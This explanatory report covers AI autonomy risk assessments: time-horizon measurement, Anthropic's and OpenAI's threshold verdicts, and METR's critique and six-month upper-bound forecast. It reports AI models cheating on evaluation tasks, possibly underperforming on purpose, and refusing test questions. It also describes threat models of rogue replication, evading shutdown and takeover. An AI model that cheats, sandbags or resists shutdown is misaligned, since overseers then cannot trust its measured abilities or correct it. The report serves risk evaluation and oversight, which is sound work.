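# Judging the current model or projecting the trend in AI autonomy risk assessments

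## What autonomy assessments measure and what their verdicts decide

An autonomy assessment examines how much work an AI model can complete without human help and whether that ability has become dangerous. AI companies assess their own models, usually around the time of a release, and outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR also publish assessments. Each assessment ends in a verdict about risk, which companies use to help decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

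### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A developer's safety framework is its public policy on catastrophic risk. It describes how the company will look for AI abilities that could lead to a catastrophe and what it will do if it finds them. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, credits Anthropic with publishing the first such policy, in September 2023. The frameworks began as voluntary, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary.

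Frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the developer sets in advance and that trigger extra safeguards or other duties. The simplest version is an if-then rule. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the verdict on a model directly affected which safeguards it needed. The company could deploy a model under existing protections if its abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed stronger safeguards, and the company could deploy it once those were in place, with stopgap measures until they were ready.

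Crossing a threshold can also oblige a developer to write a document. In early 2026, Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to produce an "affirmative case" identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company still published a report on the model's sabotage risk.

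Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy and loosened the link between thresholds and obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, pairs each threshold with a list of the company's own plans and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. For automated research, the company's own plans include ambitious security projects and complete logs of its AI development work, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. A firmer requirement applies if a risk report covers a model past that threshold and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic must then give at least one external reviewer a fuller version and let the reviewer publish an opinion. Crossing a threshold can thus delay a release under one policy and require an outside review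 under another, so a verdict means little unless the reader knows what the policy requires as a result.

Verdicts appear in system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies a model at its release and reports the developer's tests and safety conclusions. Risk reports are periodic, and Anthropic issues one every three to six months, independently of releases. Each covers every model the company has deployed to the public by a given date, along with some that it uses only internally. Risk reports also have a wider scope than system cards, covering how much risk remains after the company's safeguards and why the company believes the benefits justify it. If a new model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis without waiting for the next report. Developers write both kinds of document themselves, and GovAI notes that the risk reports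 still rest largely on self-reporting.

### The two threats

AI research automation means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the work of developing better AI. In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, METR set the level of concern at AI making researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without AI assistance, or causing a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, in some other way. The tenfold threshold is demanding because a year of research would have to fit into about five weeks, and the work that still needed a person could take at most a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. Developers may set different thresholds. Anthropic's current one mainly concerns how fast AI capabilities improve, and that pace need not double when researchers become twice as productive.

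Rogue replication means AI systems acquiring and keeping the resources to run independently of humans, and evading attempts to shut them down. A model doing this would face opposition, for instance from police or anti-fraud teams, so METR expects it would need to be reliable at far more complex operations than coding tests contain.

METR treats both abilities as precursors to an AI takeover. It thinks the risk of a takeover is probably low if AI systems lack both, although it acknowledges other possible paths, such as an AI system sabotaging work inside the company that built it. Either ability could do harm before a model's public release, because the developer will already be using the model internally. METR therefore focuses on what further development might produce, beyond the model it is evaluating. Its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not cover misuse, weapons, persuasion or the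 model's alignment, so a reassuring verdict on autonomy does not rule out risks in those areas.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Either threat is hard to measure with a single test, so assessors usually substitute a more general measure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

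Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and based each task's length on how long people take to complete it. The shortest take seconds and the longest many hours. For most of the longer tasks, they timed professionals with about five years' experience on average, who worked in the same computer environment as the AI and earned bonuses for finishing and for being fast. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of one hour, one hour and eight hours give a length of two hours, while an ordinary average would be three hours and twenty minutes. David Rein, one of the paper's co-authors, told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the researchers chose this method because some people take much longer than others, and they did not want the slow ones to dominate. The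 researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no usable human times.

Most benchmarks grade questions by how few people can answer them. Rein's reason for using task length instead was that models could already solve Olympiad mathematics but still failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. Timing people who already have the expertise removes some of the specialist knowledge from the measure, leaving something closer to the number of steps a task requires.

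Next the model attempts every task several times, using a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and keeps it going from one step to the next. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the level the human professionals achieved. METR's reviewers change a success to a failure if the model clearly cheated.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

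p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the probability that the model succeeds. The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and β, where β is how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes for 50% success and about 30 minutes for 80%. Those two points imply a β of about 0.8 and determine the rest of the curve. The examples below come from Kwa and colleagues' task set, and each percentage is the success rate the curve gives for any task of that length.

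| Human time | Example of a task that long | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 98% |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 91% |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 71% |
| 8 hours | Make a program for testing share trades 30 times faster with custom graphics-chip code | 29% |

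A model with a horizon of under three hours would thus fail about 30% of hour-long tasks and complete almost 30% of day-long ones. For a threat that requires long stretches without a serious mistake, the 80% figure is arguably more informative than the 50% figure, and it is less than a fifth as long. Developers and evaluators would also like to know the 99% figure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it keeps its measurements, explains that there is none because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

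The point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, largely because the result depends on which tasks were selected. The 50% success rate applies to tasks of that length as a group, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

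The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. METR finds that models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times are for people new to the project, such as freelancers or recent hires, and an insider would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, which matters a lot when applying the number to a real threat.

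The formula also assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Equal multiples on METR's chart therefore don't always represent equal amounts of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

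### Doubling time

Each model has its own time horizon, and the doubling time is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double as new ones are released. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date, from 2019 to early 2025, and fitted a straight line. The slope corresponded to a doubling every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. If h is the horizon today and D is the doubling time, the trend gives a horizon of h × 2^(T/D) after a time T. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year.

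Progress has since sped up. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

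Researchers know the growth rate of AI time horizons better than they know the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. Such errors mostly affect all models alike, so they change the estimated horizons without changing the growth rate much. The estimates are therefore more reliable for projecting growth than for judging whether a model is above or below a fixed threshold.

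### Has it crossed, and when will it?

Developers and evaluators can use this evidence to judge whether the model under review has crossed the threshold, or to predict when models on the same path will cross it. The first is a current-model verdict, and it rests on evidence about that one model. The second is a forward-looking verdict, a conclusion about the risk from models expected within a stated period, and it needs a trend and some reason to think the trend will hold. Developers usually ask about the model they are about to release. After measuring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also asked about the following six months.

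An assessment can correctly answer "no" for the current model and "soon" for later ones. Suppose that a developer sets its threshold at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, a working week, and its new model measures 10 hours. (The case is invented, and Anthropic's real threshold contains no figure in hours.) The current-model verdict is a clear no, since the model has only a quarter of the required horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, later models would reach 40 hours in eight months, so the forward-looking verdict for the coming year is yes. Over six months it would still be no, because the horizon would by then be about 28 hours, so a forward-looking verdict needs a stated period. The staff who choose safeguards for the new model can reasonably act on the "no", but a year-long security project started now would finish four months after models reached the threshold.

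*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two different verdicts that Anthropic published in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for automated AI research, though it called that assessment uncertain. In a securities filing the next day, it declared the same threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

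## Why developers judge the model under review

When developers judge a current model safe, they usually argue that it lacks the abilities a given harm requires. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, a literature review, describes this inability argument as the simplest type of safety argument. A developer can also argue that its safeguards would catch a capable model before it did harm, or that the model has no goals that would lead it to cause harm. In practice developers combine all three arguments, but for now they rely heavily on inability.

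### The inability argument, premise by premise

Applied to AI research automation, the argument runs as follows:

1. To cross the threshold, a model needs ability C, for example the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job.
2. A model with C would pass a certain set of tests, provided the testers drew out what it can do.
3. The testers did draw out what this model can do.
4. This model failed the tests.
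5. So this model lacks C and has not crossed the threshold.

If a model fails the tests under fair conditions, it lacks C. Passing does not show that it has C, because the tests sample only part of a researcher's job. When models score at or near the maximum, the tests are saturated, premise 4 is false, and the argument no longer supports any conclusion. The developer then has to find harder tests or another kind of evidence to tell whether the model has C or is only good at the tests.

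Premise 3 is hard to confirm even when a model fails a test. Testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, and some models refuse to answer or deliberately underperform. A biology test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can affect a score. The model scored 63% on 60 questions about practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, which it uses as a cautious upper bound. An argument that a model lacks an ability needs an upper bound. But OpenAI acknowledges that its capability tests in general give a lower bound, since more training, longer runs or a different scaffold might bring out abilities that the tests missed.

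A faulty test undermines premise 2. OpenAI stopped relying on OPQA, one of its older measures of self-improvement, partly because some of the problems turned out to be impossible under the test conditions, so even a model with C would have failed them.

### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of an inability argument made after most of the tests have saturated. The report covers all of the company's models, but for automated research Anthropic analysed only Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, and cleared the others because they were weaker.

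The argument was short. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.6 was "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research in key fields. It used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields, because that is the one it understands best. It considered the lack of ability sufficient to call the risk low for the time being, so this part of the report has no separate discussion of how people use the model or how it behaves. The final rating was "very low". Anthropic offered five pieces of evidence:

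| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public software benchmark | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Internal tests of improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Internal tests using scaled-down research projects | Scored 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
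| Survey of 16 technical staff | No participant believed the model met the threshold, by Anthropic's account |
| Pace of improvement from model to model | Fairly steady for about a year, a finding in which Anthropic had low confidence |

Neither set of internal tests could rule out this level of autonomy any longer. The designer of the research-project tests had set the 0.6 threshold by judgement, and Opus 4.6 narrowly passed it. In the model's system card, which *The Memo* (2026) quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that most of its automated evaluations "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out this level of autonomy. Scores on the public benchmark could still rise, but it consists of isolated software problems, and a researcher's job includes much more.

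The argument therefore rested mostly on the staff survey. Anthropic asked staff whether it was more than 50% likely that better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. The question covered better use of the same model, so it checked whether the testers had drawn out what Opus 4.6 could do and did not cover later models.

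Respondents said the model's two main gaps were that it could not manage itself through an ambiguous week-long task and that it lacked the knowledge of the organisation that a person would use to set priorities. They also thought it had plenty of "raw power" but poor taste, and that it was bad at revising a plan when new information came in. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. These answers describe the job much better than a benchmark score does, but they are opinions, based partly on versions of the model that Anthropic had not finished training.

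Anthropic wrote in the report that within a few years AI might be able to do most or all of the work of advancing key fields, including AI itself, but this did not affect the rating. The company planned to improve its testing and acknowledged that its reports would need to be more comprehensive if it became less confident about what Opus 4.6 could not do.

### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of its follow-up conversations with staff and other unpublished material. METR then wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

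METR objected most strongly to the answer choices. On the crucial question, the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Respondents who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would have ticked the same box, yet a 45% chance of replacing entry-level researchers is hard to reconcile with a "very low" risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage.

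The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random, their unanimous "no" would have been compatible with about one in six of all staff saying "yes". METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards low answers. Staff saw the safety level at stake in the survey's title, read in its opening line that Anthropic would use their answers to rule that level in or out, and found the crucial question under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR considered both problems minor compared with the answer choices.

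Five of the 16 respondents initially chose an option above the lowest. Anthropic contacted these five and later explained that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only the worrying answers is a flawed procedure even if nobody is pressured, because it can correct answers that were too high but not answers that were too low. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

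One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different" and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered this a significant error in the original report because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR dropped the criticism from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

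METR also doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In its earlier randomised trial, software developers overestimated how much AI was speeding them up. This bias makes the survey a poor measure, but it would make a model look more capable than it is, so it does not suggest that Anthropic understated the risk. METR was especially sceptical that staff could estimate how much a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

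Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic had tried to rule out only full automation. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results, while people choose the overall direction of the research. Progress could still become dramatically faster without full automation. Suppose that choosing the direction takes 5% of a team's time and AI does everything else almost instantly. The team would work up to 20 times as fast, twice the acceleration that METR had set as its level of concern for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. (The 5% is invented, and the computing time that experiments need would reduce the real gain.) In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic had described the dangerous capability as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but for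 Opus 4.6 it addressed only the first possibility. Premise 1 is therefore flawed, because the harm requires less capability than Anthropic tested for.

The use of AI research as a proxy had a similar weakness. METR thought AI would probably automate AI research before other dangerous fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue the point, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. METR agreed with four of the five main claims it assessed. It was uncertain about the claim connecting ability to risk, which was that being far from full automation is enough to consider the risk low.

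### Why METR still agreed

METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not carry out research and development in key fields, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of it automating any of them. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* puts the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, which fits the staff's view that it could not handle a week-long task. METR (2026) reasoned similarly in a separate review of the model's sabotage risk, which would have been less confident without several weeks of public deployment free of major incidents.

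Public use is good evidence on premise 3, which is hard to establish with company tests. A great many people with their own tools and strong incentives to automate their work had tried the model, and someone would probably have noticed a dramatic success. Public use is weaker evidence about what a developer can achieve privately with the same model. More importantly, it comes too late to inform the decision to release, and the developer has to gather it again for each new model. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that the review did not apply to that model. METR suggested that Anthropic also report more leading indicators, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

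Anthropic could veto publication of the review, under an arrangement that METR described as a pilot. It neither used the veto nor redacted anything, and METR wants future arrangements to allow only redactions. Anthropic allowed severe criticism to be published, but METR agreed with the verdict, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have treated a review that rejected it.

### OpenAI's verdicts on the GPT-6 series

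OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, High and the more serious Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. On 3 September, the company concluded the same about GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI based its September verdict on tests it had introduced with GPT-5.6, partly because models were starting to saturate an older one. The most realistic test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to fixing 32 of the bugs. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Astra also outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of speeding up the training of a small language model, but OpenAI pointed out that success with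 such a small model does not show that Astra could plan and run the training of a leading one.

The answer changed seventy-five days later, on 17 November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out with two new models. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported.

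The September verdict may well have been right, since it concerned a different model, but it was little help to anyone planning for November. In the September card, OpenAI discussed future models only in relation to biology. It was beginning to prepare for a model crossing its Critical threshold in that area, and had consulted 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders about the threats and possible safeguards. It assessed self-improvement only for Astra. Yet OpenAI had some basis for a forecast, because it regarded its debugging test as a possible early sign of rising research ability and had just seen the score go up.

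### Reasons for keeping to one model

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI described its safeguards as adapted to each model's capability profile. The November verdicts show why this is sensible. A rule that treated the whole GPT-6.2 family as High would have imposed precautions on Sol for an ability that OpenAI judged it to lack. A positive verdict also changes what the developer has to explain. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists threat modelling for AI self-improvement among the card's sections on safeguards. The same part of the September card covered only biological, chemical and cyber threats. Anthropic said it concentrated on Opus 4.6 because that was its most capable model, so a case that cleared it would clear the others too.

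The best reply is that safeguards take time to build, and a duty can begin before a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic has imposed such a duty on itself. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it knew that later models would come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research, according to a company statement in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed risky behaviors when optimizing narrow goals* (2026), so it promised sabotage reports in advance. A correction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 specified that the promise covered all future frontier models more capable than Opus 4.5.

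OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity shows the problem with finding out late. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for identifying progress and planning what to do as capabilities emerge. In the same statement, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. After reaching that conclusion, OpenAI tightened its internal safeguards and paused work that did not comply with them. A forecast might have given its staff more time to prepare, but it might also have led OpenAI to restrict work on a model that turned out to be harmless.

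A second argument for the narrow verdict is that other people can check it. METR could measure Opus 4.6 and the public could use it, but nobody can test a model that does not exist. Outsiders can make this argument on the developers' behalf, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives it in these documents. It is a good argument, but it favours current-model verdicts less than it seems to. A dated forecast can also be checked once the date arrives. If OpenAI had predicted in September that none of its models would reach High before December, the prediction would have failed publicly on 17 November. Anthropic's verdict on Opus 4.6, by contrast, depended on a private survey, and METR learned of the missing answer only through correspondence with the company.

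Developers also judge the model under review because they are responsible for what they release. A company can withhold a model that fails. It cannot vouch for its competitors' products, and it may not know how its own next model will turn out until training is well under way. However, it chooses what to train next and knows more about those plans than any outsider. Its responsibility also starts before release, with internal use. In February, Anthropic looked beyond its own products and judged that the risk from automated research would be very low across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. If a company can assess that hypothetical case, it can say something about its own next model, with suitable uncertainty. It could also write an assessment to cover later models up to a stated level of ability.

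Some commentators suspect that developers judge the model under review out of self-interest. Crossing a threshold brings extra work and scrutiny, so a company has an interest in asking a narrow question to which the answer is still "no". The incentive is real, but there is little direct evidence that it determines the verdicts. METR criticised several features of Anthropic's survey that could make a model look less capable, but did not accuse the company of bad faith. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that by August Anthropic had replaced its simpler threshold definitions with more detailed ones, which could reflect either self-interest or a better understanding of the risk. OpenAI has published unwelcome verdicts on its own flagship models, rating GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement.

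## How METR turned a capability trend into a risk verdict

In August 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and also judged future models, concluding that further "incremental development" of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to lead to AI research automation or rogue replication. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the evaluation as a big step forward in assessing the risk from "a new model, or near-future models". The evaluation drew on two new kinds of evidence. An automated monitor searched GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and OpenAI answered a checklist of questions meant to show whether the test results could be misleading.

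METR defined incremental development as a gain no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5, without risky changes to the model's architecture or to what it could access. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on the original task suite and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes, an increase by a factor of about 1.5. If time horizon is a fair proxy for general capability, the August verdict covered models with horizons of up to about 3 hours 20 minutes. The verdict was not tied to a date, so anyone who wanted to know whether it applied to OpenAI's next model had to test that model first, which defeats much of the purpose of a forecast. METR later acknowledged the risk of circularity and decided to define its forecasts by inputs, such as calendar time or growth in computing power.

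GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was within the August limit, and in November METR classed it as a low-risk incremental improvement. For later models, METR replaced the limit with a six-month period.

### From one measurement to an upper bound

METR estimated the most capable model that OpenAI could plausibly have by April 2026, then asked whether even that model would be dangerous. It worked in five steps:

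1. It checked that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was on trend. The model's horizon lay between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. A result far above both would have made past growth a poor guide to the next six months.
2. It resampled its own test data. Each sample was a random draw from the results, with some tasks repeated and others missing, and gave one growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years and one starting horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Taking both from the same sample allows for errors that affect all models alike.
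3. It moved the starting point 60 days into the past, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the release. This added two months of growth to every projection.
4. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one in forty exceeded. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes.
5. It compared this level of ability with what each of the two threats would require.

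The resulting bound was deliberately high. To grow from 2 hours 42 minutes in late September to 13 hours 25 minutes in April, the horizon would have to double about every three months. Starting from the top of the model's confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, it would have to double only every five or six months. A central projection, starting from 2 hours 42 minutes and doubling every four months, would have given about nine hours.

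METR then set a ceiling of 20 hours to allow for other ways of doing the calculation, because it believed most reasonable methods would give a bound below that. Outsiders can't fully check this ceiling because METR used confidential information to justify it. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and received the confidential information later.

A projection like this multiplies any error in the starting point, so METR looked for ways it might have underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had marked 14 attempts as failures because the model clearly cheated, and counting them as successes raised the horizon to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Both changes together gave about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR considered still far from concerning. That is fair for the current model, but the treatment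 of cheating already mattered more to the forecast. The bound was about five times the starting estimate, and the same growth from 5 hours 15 minutes would reach 26 hours by April, well past the ceiling.

The other checks gave less cause for doubt. OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to do worse than METR's, and letting the model write more than 5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt helped only modestly. The model failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR thought would take a programmer more than 20 hours. A search of 81 transcripts found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, although METR called its evidence for this weak.

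### Comparing the bound with the threats

Even at the ceiling, METR expected models to fail at least half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it or writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. It expected the 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, so models would also fail more than a fifth of the time on some day-long tasks.

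That level of reliability seemed too low for either threat. METR argued that to speed up AI research tenfold, models would have to do nearly all the engineering with very little supervision, because in at least some areas reviewing and correcting an AI's code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Rogue replication also looked very unlikely, because it involves complex operations and active opponents. METR expected models to do worse in real work than in its tests, which made the bound even more generous. It concluded that the risk of an AI takeover from on-trend OpenAI models over the next six months was "very low".

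This forecast gave grounds for reassurance, whereas forecasts of AI progress often serve as warnings. It extended the inability argument to models that nobody could test yet. If the best model OpenAI could plausibly build by April would lack the necessary abilities, so would anything weaker. This argument needs a high percentile of the forecast, because the danger is underestimating progress. Showing that models *will* cross a threshold within six months would need a low percentile, and the same data could fail to support either conclusion.

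METR's comparison with the threats was much less exact than its projection. METR considered 20 hours to be below the level that either threat requires, but it did not say what horizon would be high enough, so a reader can't work out how long the reassurance should last. If models became dangerous at 40 hours, then with a four-month doubling time they would get there four months after reaching the 20-hour ceiling. If the dangerous level were 160 hours, it would take a year. METR's percentile doesn't include this uncertainty, which comes from judgement about the threats and would remain even if the forecast of the horizon were perfect.

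### What the verdict took for granted

The 97.5th percentile reflects luck in the choice of tasks and uncertainty about past growth, but it holds only if growth continues in the same way. METR could not rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, so the percentile does not mean there was a 97.5% chance that OpenAI's models would stay below the bound. The trend covered several years, yet METR had been using it to make forecasts for only about eight months.

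METR also relied on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. Several concerned the measurement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, that it did not depend on the model for critical safety work, and that it did not let the model perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

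OpenAI said the model's measured abilities were consistent with the growth in the effective computing power used for training. This bore more directly on the forecast because it was evidence that no jump in abilities had happened so far, though it could not rule out one in the following six months. METR hoped to work with developers, who know their own plans, to catch breaks in the trend early, but in November it assumed there would be none.

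OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published evaluation. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

### How the bound held up

April 2026 has passed, so later measurements can test the bound. However, METR changed its task suite in January, which complicates the comparison. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

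The estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose too, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 57 minutes. Raising the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by the same proportion gives just under 20 hours. METR's later estimate on the old suite was 2 hours 53 minutes, which would make the converted bound about 18 hours. This crude conversion probably gives too low a figure, because the new suite also made past growth look faster.

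| Model | Developer | Date | 50% time horizon on the new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 5 hours 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

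The best result among the OpenAI models in the table was about half the original bound and a third of the converted one. But the record has a gap, because in May METR listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had no time horizon.

The forecast covered only OpenAI, so results from Anthropic's models could not prove it wrong, but they show how fast a leading developer could move in the same period. Opus 4.6 came close to the original bound in February. Mythos Preview passed the original bound in March, although its minimum of 16 hours was still below the converted bound. A regulator who had read the November verdict as covering the whole industry would have had much less margin than the OpenAI results suggest.

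Forecasts closer to the middle of the range did worse. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast that the best horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and the higher figure allowed for faster recent growth. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours as early as February. METR used a high percentile, which left room for much of the acceleration that a central forecast missed.

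The figures for Anthropic's models are uncertain, though. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6 in several defensible ways, most of which lower it. Using only the private tasks lowers it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

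Failures on the easiest tasks can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The real model sometimes fails at trivial tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. On 3 March, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made every curve too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut turns 15 hours into 12, enough to move a model from above the original bound to below it.

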